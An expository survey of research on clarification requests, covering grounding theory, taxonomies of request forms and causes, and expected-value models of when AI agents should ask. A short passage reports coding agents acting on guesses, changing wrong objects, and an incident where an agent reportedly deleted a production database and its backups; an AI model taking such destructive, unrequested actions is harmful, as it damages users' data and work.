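# Clarification requests in dialogue research and the assistance-game argument for asking

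## What a clarification request is

A clarification request is an utterance that asks about an earlier utterance the asker could not fully hear, understand or act on. Examples include "Pardon?", "Which Anna?" and "Do you mean this Friday or next?" In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) compared 12 languages from eight families and found that all of them have a system by which the recipient of an unclear message signals trouble and the sender repairs it. Designers of dialogue systems, search engines and AI agents have also had to decide when their programs should ask for clarification.

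A listener who does not ask has to guess. Schegloff's *Presequences and indirection* discusses a family about to sit down to dinner. The mother is going to a meeting that evening and asks Russ, "Do you know who's going to that meeting?" Russ expects to hear some news and answers "Who". His mother replies that she doesn't know. The wrong guess adds two short turns to the conversation before Russ sees that she wanted the information from him and offers a couple of names.

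Mistakes are harder to undo when the listener is a software agent, a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by operating other software. In *AppWorld-UL*, Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who tells an agent to "return the shirt I bought last week" when the order history shows several recent shirts. An agent that picks the most likely one may return the wrong shirt, and the user may not find out until the refund arrives.

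Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured how often such guesses fail. They gave coding agents routine maintenance jobs, such as deleting stale branches of a code repository, and varied the wording of the instructions while keeping the job the same. When the instruction named its target in full, the agent did what was intended and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which it acted. At the vaguest level, where phrases like "the old one" fitted several candidates, that share fell to 8.6%, and the agent changed a wrong object in 75.1% of the runs in which it acted. The experimenters switched off confirmation prompts and used mostly small models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so the results apply to unsupervised agents of modest strength. As an example of real damage, Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent reportedly working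 on a test environment deleted the production database and its backups.

### Ambiguity and underspecification

A request is ambiguous when it has two or more readings. *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle, 2024) gives an example of an ambiguous sentence: "Andrei looked at the green bag with a telescope." Either Andrei used the telescope or the bag had one in it.

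A request is underspecified when it has one reading but leaves out details that the listener needs to carry it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of a speaker with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto who announces a visit to "one of my sisters". The meaning of the phrase is clear, but someone asked to book the ticket wouldn't know which city the speaker is going to.

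Researchers use "ambiguous" and "underspecified" differently. Wildenburg and colleagues treat every ambiguous sentence as underspecified, since something outside the sentence has to settle the reading. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) locates ambiguity in the language itself and underspecification in the relation between a request and its context, so a request with several plausible interpretations can count as underspecified. The narrower definitions are worth keeping because ambiguity and underspecification call for different questions. Someone who receives an ambiguous request can list the readings and ask which one the speaker meant. They can't do this with an underspecified request unless the context supplies a list of options, as the order history does with the shirts.

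There is some experimental evidence that agents behave differently when information is ambiguous than when it is missing. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 agent tasks so that the goal, the context or the constraints became either ambiguous or missing. In a file-counting task, the ambiguous version asks for a suitable summary of a file, while the other version names the file but no deliverable. Missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did, for goals, context and constraints alike. But nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask could end the run with its task unfinished. When the researchers estimated what full answers would have been worth, the order reversed for goals. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) observed in tests on a single model, Gemini 3 Flash, that vague stand-ins such as "the file"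 often led to confident wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the information may let an agent notice that something is missing. Both results fit the idea that agents are more likely to ask when information is obviously missing than when a vague phrase looks complete.

Neither ambiguity nor underspecification is enough to justify a question. "I ordered filet mignon", another example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, leaves open whether the meat should arrive cooked or raw. A waiter or butcher who asked would seem odd, because the setting makes the answer clear. A question is justified only if the listener can't fill the gap from everything else they know, and the gap affects what happens next.

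### Questions that are not clarification requests

Purver, Ginzburg and Healey's *On the Means for Clarification in Dialogue* defines clarification requests by their subject, which is the content or form of a previous utterance that the asker did not fully understand. The wording of an utterance is a poor guide to whether it is a clarification request. In the paper's invented example, a booking system asks whether the caller would like to travel via Paris or Amsterdam, and the caller says "Paris?" A system that treats this as an answer will send a ticket to a caller who only wanted to know more about the option.

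An ordinary information question takes the earlier utterance as understood and asks for something new about the world. *A recipe for annotating grounded clarifications* (Benotti and Blackburn, 2021) builds on Malte Gabsdil's test for distinguishing such questions from clarification requests, which is whether the question sounds natural after an acknowledgement. When a sergeant reports an accident, the lieutenant can naturally reply "Ok. Who is hurt?", so the question is an ordinary one. If someone remarks that there are only two people in the class, the reply "Ok, two people?" sounds wrong because the speaker accepts the remark and queries it at the same time. "Two people?" is therefore a clarification request.

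The test needs refining because "ok" can mean anything from "I heard you" to "I have done it". Benotti and Blackburn therefore ask whether the question could follow evidence of success at a particular level of understanding. A person told to take the stairs might say "Ok, do I take the stairs up or down?", where "ok" means only that they understood the words. After "Ok, I did it", the same question no longer makes sense as a query about that instruction. Earlier researchers tended to class such questions as plain questions. Benotti and Blackburn count them as clarification requests, and the definition at the start of this section follows them by including the ability to act.

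Requests for permission are another distinct type. Chen and colleagues describe a purchase whose price has gone up since the user asked for it. The agent knows which product the user wants and how to buy it, and lacks only the authority to spend the extra money. Huang and colleagues count both requests for information and requests for permission as "clarification", so their rates of asking are not directly comparable with counts that exclude requests for permission.

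An offer of options presents several ways of doing what the speaker asked. A programmer's assistant might offer either to patch an old function or to rewrite it, and either would satisfy the request as stated. "The red or the blue jacket?" has the same grammatical form, but it is a clarification request because the speaker had one jacket in mind and the listener does not know which. The distinction is less clear when the speaker turns out to care a great deal about which method is used.

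These distinctions change the numbers considerably. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified the reasons the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped work on its own initiative, using a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches, at 35%. Clarifying a vague or incomplete request accounted for 13%, and seeking approval for 11%. A language model assigned these labels, so the exact shares may be inaccurate, but counting every stop as a clarification request would overstate the number of stops made to clarify a request several times over.

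### Four things a listener may be unsure of

A listener may ask for clarification because they missed some of the words. In a conversation that Purver and colleagues take from the British National Corpus, Laura asks for some toast, Jan says "Some?", and Laura answers "Toast", the only word in doubt.

A listener may also hear the words but not know what they refer to. In another conversation from the same corpus, George mentions a piece of spunyarn, a kind of tarred rope. "Spunyarn?" says his listener. George assumes a problem of hearing and confirms the word, so the listener has to try again, asking, "What's spunyarn?" The example shows why it is useful to distinguish between the possible objects of uncertainty, because an answer that addresses the wrong one does not resolve the listener's uncertainty.

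A listener may also know what every word refers to and still be unsure what the speaker wants done. At dinner, Russ knew which meeting his mother meant but misjudged why she asked about it. When following instructions, listeners are often unsure about the next step. Benotti and Blackburn quote a game in which one player directs another through a virtual building. The second player finds the right cabinet and asks, "so how do I open it?"

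Benotti and Blackburn sort these problems into four levels, taken from the psychologist Herbert Clark: attending to the speaker, perceiving the words, recognising what the speaker means, and taking up what the speaker proposes. Each level depends on the ones below it. "Are you talking to me?" addresses a problem at the lowest level. The level of the problem affects whether a listener asks. In the experiments of Ji and colleagues, agents asked more often as the target became less certain. Vagueness about the intended action had a less regular effect, and agents asked less often again when the intention was vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent something definite to ask about, while a very vague intention does not.

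The ladder does not cover the last kind of uncertainty, which concerns what the speaker values more generally. "Book a reasonable flight", one of the sample requests that Pu and colleagues use, leaves the budget open, and a single figure would settle it for this trip. But how the traveller weighs money against travel time is a lasting preference that also affects the next flight, hotels, and requests nobody has made yet. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* makes a similar distinction between gaps an agent can fill by looking something up and questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle.

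A question about someone's values that doesn't refer back to an earlier utterance falls outside the definition of a clarification request, even though it is still asking. Much of the disagreement over whether different researchers recommend the same thing comes from this difference between asking and requesting clarification.

### Belief, reward and policy

In mathematical models of such listeners, an agent's **belief** is a probability distribution over something it cannot observe, such as the user's intention. Suppose the order history shows a blue shirt and a white one, and the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the user means the blue one. Its belief is then 70% for the blue shirt and 30% for the white one.

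A **reward function** assigns each outcome a number representing how much the person wants it. Suppose returning the right shirt has a reward of 10, returning the wrong one has a reward of −20, and having to answer a question subtracts 1. The **expected value** of an action is the average of its possible rewards, weighted by their probabilities. If the blue shirt has a 0.7 probability of being right, returning it without asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Asking first has a higher expected value, 10 − 1 = 9, if the user answers truthfully and the agent understands the answer.

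If the agent is instead 98% sure, acting at once has an expected value of 9.4, which is better than asking. With these numbers, acting becomes the better choice at about 97%. Pu and colleagues state the general rule for agents on long tasks, which is to ask when the expected value of the information exceeds the downsides of asking. These include the interruption, the delay while work waits for an answer, and the trust an agent loses by asking too much. Each is hard to quantify reliably, and Pu and colleagues leave the full calculation to future work.

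A **policy** is a rule that assigns an action to every situation the system may face. A simple example is "Ask if you are less than 97% sure, otherwise return the more likely shirt."

Most conversations take more than one step, and researchers often model these with a **POMDP**, short for partially observable Markov decision process, which describes acting step by step when part of the situation is hidden. The model specifies the possible situations, the actions open to the system, how each action changes the situation, what the system observes afterwards, and the rewards. "Markov" means that the next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken. The system keeps a belief about the situation and revises it after each observation, such as a spoken answer that it may have misheard. Its policy specifies which action to take given each belief. A question is one more action in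 such a model. Asking it doesn't change the physical situation, but it is worthwhile when the answer improves the system's belief in a way that makes its later actions sufficiently better.

In the example, the machine knows the reward function but not the choice of shirt. To represent uncertainty about what the person values, a modeller can also hide the reward function, so the machine has to learn how much the person minds a wrong return, or whether they want to return anything at all.

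### Two literatures that recommend asking

Researchers who study conversation, dialogue systems and search have long treated a question as a way to fix a problem in the current exchange. Search is a typical case. People often express what they are looking for ambiguously, as *A Survey of Conversational Search* (Mo, Mao and colleagues, 2024) explains, and a system that detects this can ask what they mean before it answers. Since 2016, a separate line of work in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want, has also found reasons for a machine to ask or to hold back. This work uses assistance games, which are formal models in which a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows. Do the two literatures give the same reason for asking, and did one derive from the other? The second question needs some care, because one idea can be decades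 older than the other and still have played no part in its origin. Either of them, or neither, may be the reason present-day assistants ask questions.

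## Grounding: how speakers establish that they have been understood

Psychologists who study conversation treat the clarification request as part of grounding, the process by which people establish that a listener has understood a speaker. If Ann tells Bob "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job, Bob may miss the remark, hear "She's sleeping", think Ann means Diane, or think Connie is leaving her husband. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, use this example to argue against theories in which whatever a speaker says automatically enters the common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that the parties take themselves to share. They also reject the weaker view that a remark counts as understood unless somebody complains, because people look for positive signs of understanding too.

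The amount of evidence of understanding that speakers need depends on the purpose of the conversation. Under the grounding criterion, speaker and listener must both believe, and take each other to believe, that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, give the example of a man telling a woman where he lives. She needs every turn of the route if she plans to drive to his house, but only a vague idea if they are making small talk at a party, where asking about street names would be odd.

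### Presentation and acceptance

Clark and Schaefer call a completed piece of conversation a contribution and divide it into two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker offers an utterance, assuming that strong enough evidence from the listener will show that it was understood. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives evidence of understanding, assuming that the speaker will notice it and also conclude that the listener has understood. Until both phases are complete, the speaker has uttered a sentence but has not yet succeeded in telling or asking anyone anything.

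Clark and Schaefer list five kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. The listener keeps paying attention.
2. The listener starts the relevant next contribution, for example by answering a question.
3. The listener acknowledges the utterance with a nod or an "uh huh".
4. The listener demonstrates understanding, for example with a paraphrase.
5. The listener repeats all or part of the utterance word for word.

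An "uh huh" is itself an utterance that the other person has to understand. Clark and Schaefer argue that this doesn't go on for ever because people expect each acceptance to need weaker evidence than the one before. In one recorded exchange, a speaker gives a book's identification number as "F six two", the listener repeats it, the speaker says "yes", and the listener says thank you. The repetition is strong evidence of understanding, the "yes" is weaker, and moving on to the thanks is weaker still.

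### How a question opens and closes a side sequence

When a listener has trouble understanding, the acceptance phase gets longer. In another of Clark and Schaefer's recordings, one man asks another what they should do about "this boy". The second man isn't sure which boy is meant and says, "Duveen?" The first says "m", a British "yes". The second then answers the original question by proposing to write and say that he cannot teach at the institute.

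The opening question is a presentation. "Duveen?" begins its acceptance phase by showing that the listener heard the question but isn't certain whom it concerns. It is also a presentation itself, a smaller question within the first, and the first man answers it with "m". Conversation analysts call these two turns a side sequence. The original question is still unanswered, so neither man has to announce a return to it. The second man's answer closes the side sequence by showing that he has understood the "m", and it also shows that he has understood the original question.

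People can tell only in retrospect when a contribution was complete. In one conversation, a speaker asks who evaluates a property and is told that the building society's surveyor does. "No," the speaker replies, "I meant who decides what price it'll go on the market". The answer had looked like acceptance of the question but turned out to be evidence of a misunderstanding.

### Who repairs the trouble

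Clark and Schaefer built on work by sociologists. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977), in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, studied a large collection of recorded talk. They use "repair" for any way of dealing with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding, even when nobody has made an error, as when a speaker searches for a forgotten name. They distinguish the person who starts a repair from the person who completes it. In a typical clarification request, the listener starts the repair and the speaker completes it.

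Speakers start most repairs themselves and usually finish them within the same turn. Listeners nearly always wait until the turn is over, and often a moment longer, which gives the speaker another chance to make the repair. Even then, they tend to point out the problem without fixing it. In one example, a boy counting aloud during a game of tag goes from six to "eleven eight nine ten". Two girls who could have supplied the right number question him instead. The first lets him finish and then asks, "Eleven? eight, nine, ten?" He repeats the mistake, the second girl says "Eleven?", and he corrects himself to seven.

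Schegloff and colleagues call this pattern a preference for self-correction. By "preference" they mean a regularity in how people organise turns, not a wish, so their account leaves open why the pattern exists. They also found that listeners favour questions that locate the trouble precisely. For example, one listener began to repeat part of an answer, "Til-", then broke off to ask whether the speaker meant a week from tomorrow.

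### Least collaborative effort

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain these habits by the principle of least collaborative effort, which holds that people try to minimise the total work they do together, from the start of a contribution until they both accept it. A speaker who fixes a slip at once saves the listener from having to ask about it, which makes the conversation two turns shorter. "Putting a shoe on?" is a better question than "What?" because the speaker learns from it which part of the description needs attention.

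The principle also explains why speakers don't always choose words that would prevent a question. They may lack the time, the description may be too complex to take in at once, or they may not know what the listener will recognise. In those cases it can take less effort to try a rough description and let the listener ask.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs tested this account with eight pairs of Stanford students, who sat on either side of an opaque screen. Each student had the same 12 cards, each showing an abstract figure made from tangram pieces. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order and needed to get the other, the matcher, to arrange hers the same way. They could talk freely. Each pair did this six times, with the same figures in a new order each time.

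One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the sixth trial, the director called it "the ice skater". Across all pairs, directors used an average of 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 on the last, and their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. Between the same two trials, matchers' requests for more description fell from 36% of placements to 3%, and their requests to confirm a detail fell from 37% to 2%. Partners needed fewer words and questions because they had agreed on a way of seeing each figure.

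A simpler explanation is that descriptions shrink as fewer cards remain to choose from. Within the first trial, directors did use 4.6 fewer words with each successive position. In the last trial the drop was only 0.4 words per position, although the number of remaining cards fell in the same way. This comparison is not decisive, because descriptions were down to eight words per figure by then and left little to cut. But Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also cite earlier experiments by Krauss and Weinheimer, who found that speakers shortened their descriptions only if the listener could talk back.

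A later experiment, reported in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding* (Clark and Krych, 2004), measured what people lose when they can't ask questions. Directors explained to builders how to make ten simple Lego models. When the partners could talk but the director couldn't see the builder's blocks, 5% of the models contained a mistake. When builders worked from a recording, which they could stop and rewind, 39% did. The instructions seem to have been largely at fault, since one builder got all ten models wrong using the worst recording and a second builder using the same recording got nine wrong. The recording removed every kind of feedback, so the difference is not due to clarification requests alone. When the partners could talk and the director could also see the blocks, average building time fell from 194 seconds to 90, because the builder didn't have to tell the director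 that a block was in the right place.

### How the medium changes the cost of asking

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, extended the idea of least collaborative effort to telephones, letters, email and other media. They list eight properties that a medium may have, which they call constraints on grounding. Each affects whether a listener needs to ask and how easily they can:

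- **Copresence:** The parties share a physical setting, so a listener can point at a flower and ask, "This one?"
- **Visibility:** They can see each other, so a puzzled look may be enough to prompt an explanation.
- **Audibility:** They can hear each other, so a rising tone turns a repeated word into a question.
- **Cotemporality:** A message arrives as the speaker produces it, so an answer can come within seconds.
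- **Simultaneity:** Both can send at once, so a listener can signal trouble in the middle of an utterance.
- **Sequentiality:** Unrelated messages don't come between turns, so it is clear what a question refers to.
- **Reviewability:** The message stays available, so a reader can check it again before asking for a repeat.
- **Revisability:** The writer can improve a message before sending it, which heads off some questions.

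Face-to-face conversation has the first six properties. Email and letters have only the last two, so questions take longer, but readers can reread a message and writers can revise it before sending, which makes some questions unnecessary.

Clark and Brennan then list eleven costs, all of which affect the decision to ask. The person producing an utterance bears the costs of formulation and production, the person receiving it bears those of reception and understanding, and both bear the other seven.

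| Cost | Effect on a clarification request |
|---|---|
| Formulation | A precise question takes more thought than "What?", though it usually gets a more useful answer. |
| Production | Typing a question takes more effort than saying it, which discourages small checks. |
| Reception | The other person has to wait for the question and then hear or read it. |
| Understanding | A question that arrives without its context, as in email, is harder to interpret. |
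| Start-up | Asking after a conversation has ended means getting the other person's attention again. |
| Delay | On the telephone, a pause to compose a good question can look like a loss of interest, so a quick, rough question may be better. By letter, the same pause goes unnoticed. |
| Asynchrony | A well-timed "Who?" shows which word caused the trouble. Without precise timing, the asker has to spell this out. |
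| Speaker change | A question and its answer require two changes of speaker. Where changes are expensive, it pays to ask several things at once. |
| Display | Where people can't point or show things, they need words to settle which object they mean. |
| Fault | A misunderstanding with grave results makes asking more worthwhile. Fear of looking foolish makes it less so. |
| Repair | If a mistake will be hard to correct later, it pays to ask before going on. |

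Clark and Brennan put no figures on these costs, but some counts fit their account. The computer scientist Traum reports in *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems* that over 93% of substantive turns in one set of spoken problem-solving dialogues drew some grounding response from the partner. The figure was 41% when people solved a mystery in a text-based virtual world with a shared whiteboard. The tasks also differed, so the medium may not explain the whole gap.

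### Grounding acts that a computer can track

Traum wanted a model that a dialogue system could use during a conversation, and he found the contribution model unsuited to this, mainly because of timing. Suppose a user says "Move the boxcar to Corning", then "and load it with oranges", and the system says "ok". On Clark and Schaefer's analysis, the two instructions form a single presentation. If the system says "ok" after each instruction, they form two. After hearing only the first instruction, the system can't tell whether the presentation is finished, so it can't work out what to do next.

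Traum also doubts that the regress of acceptances stops. If each acceptance needs weaker evidence than the last, eventually one must need no evidence at all, and the model doesn't specify when that happens. The ranking of evidence is questionable too. A paraphrase normally shows more understanding than a word-for-word repetition, which a person can produce without understanding it. Someone who carries on talking may have accepted the last remark or failed to notice it. Traum suggests asking whether the new utterance would have made sense without that remark. A short answer such as "Friday" makes sense only after a question, so it is strong evidence that the listener understood the question.

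His replacement assigns each utterance one or more of seven grounding acts: initiate, continue, acknowledge, repair, request repair, request acknowledgement, and cancel. Each act moves a unit of content from one state to another according to a fixed table, so the system can always determine what is still needed to ground the unit. Traum and his colleagues used the model in a working dialogue system.

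In the conversation about Duveen, the first man initiates a unit with his opening question, and the unit then needs an acknowledgement. The second man requests a repair by asking "Duveen?", so the first man now has to supply one. He does this by saying "M", which confirms the guess, and the unit again needs only an acknowledgement. The second man's answer provides it and grounds the unit. A system could track these steps as they happened, but it would have to reopen the unit if the first man objected later.

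Traum acknowledges weaknesses in his model. It treats content as either grounded or not, with nothing in between. It also requires the system to recognise which act an utterance performs, which is hard for an utterance like "Duveen?" because a repeated or guessed name may be an acknowledgement if it is right and a request for repair if it is wrong. The table was designed for speech and fits other media poorly. To allow for differences between media, Traum sketches a formula in which the value of a grounding act is the importance of grounding the content, multiplied by how much the act would improve its grounding, and divided by the act's cost.

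### When both parties accept and still misunderstand

Survey interviews provide a hard case for the theory. Conrad and Schober's *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys* quotes a telephone interview in which the interviewer asks whether the respondent did any work for pay last week. The respondent says he is still getting paid but school is out. The interviewer tells him, "it's your call". He says he got paid for work but wasn't at work, she says "okay", and they move on. She took this as a yes, but under the survey's definition of work for pay, the answer should have been no.

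The question appeared to be grounded, because the respondent gave a relevant answer, the interviewer acknowledged it, and neither reopened the matter. The theory allows for misunderstanding in such a case, since the grounding criterion concerns people's beliefs about each other's understanding, which can be false. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs allow for mistaken acceptance and even feigned acceptance, since a listener who questions a remark risks offending the speaker or looking ignorant. Acceptance is therefore weak evidence of understanding when a familiar phrase has an unfamiliar definition.

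The interviewer was following standard practice, which discourages interviewers from explaining terms so that every respondent hears the same question. Conrad and Schober's laboratory studies suggest that this practice can make answers less accurate. Respondents answered questions about fictional situations for which the official definitions gave a correct answer. Some situations were deliberately hard to classify, such as a receipt for a floor lamp when the question was about buying furniture. In these cases, 28% of answers were correct when interviewers could not clarify anything. This rose to 59% when interviewers could read out a definition on request, and to 87% when they could also volunteer explanations and use their own words. West, Conrad and colleagues (2018) found in *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* that this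 freer style also improved the quality of answers in a national face-to-face survey.

Volunteered explanations mattered because respondents often didn't ask for clarification. Even with the most flexible interviewers, respondents asked in only 47% of the awkward cases. The effort of asking was not the main obstacle. In a computer version of the survey, where respondents could click for a definition, they did so in 83% of awkward cases when the instructions stressed that they needed the definitions to understand the questions correctly, but in only 23% when the instructions just mentioned that definitions were available. Making it easy to ask is therefore of little use to someone who doesn't suspect a problem, so the person who knows the intended meaning has to raise the matter.

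### The charge against learned dialogue systems

Benotti and Blackburn (2021), in *Grounding as a Collaborative Process*, argue that dialogue systems built with deep learning have no collaborative grounding, the process by which speakers seek and give evidence of understanding and, in particular, recover from mistakes together. They tried to negotiate with two systems of the time. One was AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on the language model GPT-2. In the game, the player finds a purse with seven gold coins. When the player asks how many coins the purse holds, the game answers 81. When the player points out the contradiction, the story moves on to an inn.

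The other system, Facebook's BlenderBot, came closer. When a user asks whether it knows Blender, it answers as if the question were about the 3D design software. The user says this isn't what they meant, and BlenderBot replies, "Oh, I see." When the user explains that they mean the chatbot, BlenderBot says it has used the chatbot and likes "to make 3D models" with it. It used the words of an acknowledgement but kept its original interpretation. This is the most informative of their examples, because BlenderBot's training data included many conversations in which people correct one another. Benotti and Blackburn infer that more examples of successful dialogue are unlikely to be enough. They point instead to systems that represent the user's intention explicitly, so that "Sorry, I meant all-hands" can change which meeting an earlier question was about.

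A few hand-picked conversations can show that a system fails, but not how often or why. BlenderBot may never have learned to ground, or, as Benotti and Blackburn suggest, it may have lost the ability during later training on narrower data. Both systems are also far weaker than current models, so the transcripts can't show how current models behave.

Benotti and Blackburn list several objections without answering them. One is that casual chat may not need collaborative grounding, even if joint tasks do. Another, which threatens their proposal most directly, is that a deep learning model might learn some collaborative grounding without representing it explicitly. Traum had left a similar question open, asking whether a system needs a model of grounding or could simply behave as if it had one. Benotti and Blackburn propose letting people talk to a system and counting the mistakes it can't recover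 from, a test that works whether or not the system has such a model.

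## Kinds of clarification request

When a booking system offers a route via Paris or Amsterdam and the caller replies "Paris?", the system has to recognise the clarification request and work out what the caller needs to know. Purver and colleagues list three answers that might help. "Yes, Paris" suits a caller who isn't sure they heard the word correctly, and "Paris, France" suits one who wonders which Paris the system means. A caller who wants to compare the options needs to hear that Paris is quicker and Amsterdam cheaper. Researchers have approached the problem of telling these needs apart by sorting the requests people make in recorded conversations, either by their wording and meaning or by the failure that prompted them.

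### Forms and readings

Purver and colleagues classify each request by its form (how the asker phrases it) and its reading (what the asker wants to know). Many forms are "reprises", which echo all or part of the utterance being queried. The examples below come from the British National Corpus, and the percentages are shares of all the requests found there.

| Form | How it works | Example | Share |
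|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | A stock phrase | "Eh?" | 30.7% |
| Reprise fragment | Repeats the part in doubt | "Two people?" after "There's only two people in the class" | 29.1% |
| Non-reprise | Spells out what the asker wants to know | "What do you mean?" | 13.6% |
| Reprise sluice | Cuts the question down to a question word | "Who?" after "sorry she's taken" | 12.8% |
| Reprise sentence | Repeats the whole utterance, sometimes with a question word put in | "You phoned him?" or "He's what?" | 8.9% |
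| Gap filler | Completes an unfinished utterance | "Tacos?" when a speaker trails off after "enchiladas or" | 3.8% |
| Gap | Repeats the words just before the part in doubt | "Some?" after "Can I have some toast please?" | 0.5% |

Suppose someone asks "Did Bo leave?" and the listener replies "Bo?" On the clausal reading, the reply means "Are you asking whether Bo left?" On the constituent reading, it means "Who is Bo?", and on the lexical reading, it means "Did you say 'Bo'?" On the correction reading, the listener suspects a slip and asks whether the speaker meant to say something else. In the corpus, 46.5% of requests had a clausal reading, 35.0% lexical, 14.5% constituent and 2.4% correction. The few remaining requests expressed surprise, amusement or outrage.

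These figures come from about 150,000 words of transcribed speech. Purver and colleagues took 200 consecutive speaker turns from each of 59 transcripts, to cover a range of regions, ages and settings, and searched them by hand. Clarification requests made up just under 3% of sentences overall and just under 4% in everyday talk, which excludes settings such as lessons and business meetings. Over 96% of requests concerned something at most four sentences back, so a system needs only a short record of the conversation to interpret nearly all of them.

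The form of a request partly indicates its reading. About four in five conventional requests, such as "Pardon?", had a lexical reading, and 87% of fragments had a clausal one. No sluice or reprise sentence needed a constituent reading. But fragments occurred with all four readings, so a system can't interpret them by form alone. One expert did all the annotation for this study, so it is unclear whether another annotator would have chosen the same readings.

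### One form, two readings

When a request was ambiguous, Purver and colleagues looked at how the other person answered and whether the asker seemed satisfied. In the spunyarn exchange, George took his listener's "Spunyarn?" as clausal, but the listener then asked "What's spunyarn?", a constituent question. Purver and colleagues concluded that the listener had wanted the constituent reading from the start, and they marked both questions that way. In another recording, a speaker mentions "Taz", a listener asks "Tazmania?" and the speaker says "Yeah". The listener asks nothing more, so Purver and colleagues kept the clausal reading.

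Rodríguez and Schlangen (2004), in *Form, Intonation and Function of Clarification Requests in German task-oriented spoken dialogues*, think a different account of the spunyarn exchange is just as likely and also fits the transcript. The listener may have first wanted to confirm the word, and only then asked what it meant. An answer that satisfies the asker is also weak evidence of what the problem was, because a full answer often deals with several possible problems at once. They therefore marked such cases as ambiguous in their own work.

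Purver, Healey and colleagues, in *Answering Clarification Questions*, tested what leads people to read a clarification question one way or another. They had 28 students chat in pairs by typing from separate rooms. From time to time the server sent one student a fragment of that student's own message as a question, as if the partner had typed it. For instance, a student whose story mentioned relatives coming round received "relatives?" and explained that they were just aunts and uncles.

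When students responded to a fragment that was a content word, such as a noun or verb, they treated it as clausal 53% of the time and as constituent 29% of the time. They almost never gave either reading to function words such as prepositions. They responded to 58% of fragments that queried the first mention of a word, but to only 33% of those that queried a later mention. A system could use the type of word and whether it is a first mention to interpret a fragment, or to predict how a user will interpret one of its own.

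### Sorting requests by what went wrong

The reading of a clarification request doesn't always identify the cause of the problem. Schlangen, in *Causes and Strategies for Requesting Clarification in Dialogue*, notes that someone who replies "Who?" to "Did Bo leave?" may have missed the name, or may have heard it without knowing who Bo is. The clausal reading covers both problems, although the asker knows which one it is. Rodríguez and Schlangen add that "Why?" is hard to give a reading when it follows "Push the red button."

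Schlangen and other researchers sort requests by cause, using Clark's four levels of attention, perception, recognition and uptake. The linguist Jens Allwood independently developed a similar model. Success at one level is evidence of success at all the levels below it. If Anna tells Barny to sit down and he does, she can infer that he was paying attention, heard her and understood. If she says it in Spanish and he only repeats the word, she knows only that he heard it. A clarification request gives the speaker similar evidence. If Barny asks "Which chair?", Anna knows that he heard her but can't tell which chair she means.

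Schlangen divides the level of recognition further. A listener may not know a word ("What's a torx?"), may not know which person a name refers to ("Which Peter?"), or may be unsure whether "bank" means a financial institution or a riverside. A listener may also understand each of two sentences but not see how they connect. In his example, a witness says "Max fell. John pushed him," and the judge asks whether Max fell because John pushed him.

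Schlangen also classifies requests by how severe the problem is. A listener who says "WHO?" is asking the speaker to repeat or rephrase, while one who says "Peter Miller?" is offering a guess for the speaker to confirm. In an intermediate type, which later researchers took from Malte Gabsdil, the listener asks the speaker to choose between interpretations. Gabsdil's example is "Junior or senior?" in reply to the news that George Bush is in hospital.

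Rodríguez and Schlangen applied this approach to 22 German conversations in which one person told another how to build a model plane. They found 230 clarification requests in 3,962 turns, or 5.8%. Just over half were about reference, such as which part a phrase described or where "there" was. Another 22% were about the speaker's intention, 12% were about hearing, and 14% were ambiguous.

Their recordings also preserved intonation, which the British transcripts lacked. All but one of the requests about hearing ended on a rising tone, while about 85% of those about reference ended on a falling one. A dialogue system could use this difference to interpret a fragment.

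*Implications for Generating Clarification Requests in Task-oriented Dialogues* (Rieser and Moore, 2005) extended the scheme to 31 telephone conversations between a travel agent and customers, which contained 98 requests in 2,098 turns. Hearing problems caused 31% of the requests, probably because the line was poor. Only one of the 98 concerned a pointing word such as "there", compared with 27% in the model-plane conversations, where the partners could see the same parts. The problems a system should expect therefore depend on the setting.

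Despite these differences, most requests in both sets of conversations asked for confirmation of a guess. The share was 62% in the conversations about the model plane and 73% in those on the telephone, compared with 47% in the British National Corpus. Rieser and Moore see this as a sign that people with a task to complete check their understanding more carefully, while still trying to keep the conversation short.

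In all these studies, the annotators had to infer the cause from what people said next. Rodríguez and Schlangen had a second annotator also mark the causes, and measured the two annotators' agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.70, close to the 0.75 that Purver's group later reported for readings. Rodríguez and Schlangen note that researchers often treat values in this range as good enough only for tentative conclusions.

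An experiment can avoid this problem by creating the cause of the requests. In *Speaking through a noisy channel*, Schlangen and Fernández replaced about 10% of one speaker's signal with noise during a voice-only task. Participants made more requests of a form that researchers had already linked to trouble hearing, which supports that link.

### Requests about what the speaker wants

Requests about the speaker's purpose belong to the highest level, uptake. In Schlangen's invented examples, one listener responds to "My mother is a lawyer" by asking "Are you trying to threaten me?" Another responds to "Can you pass me the salt?" with "Is that a question or a request?"

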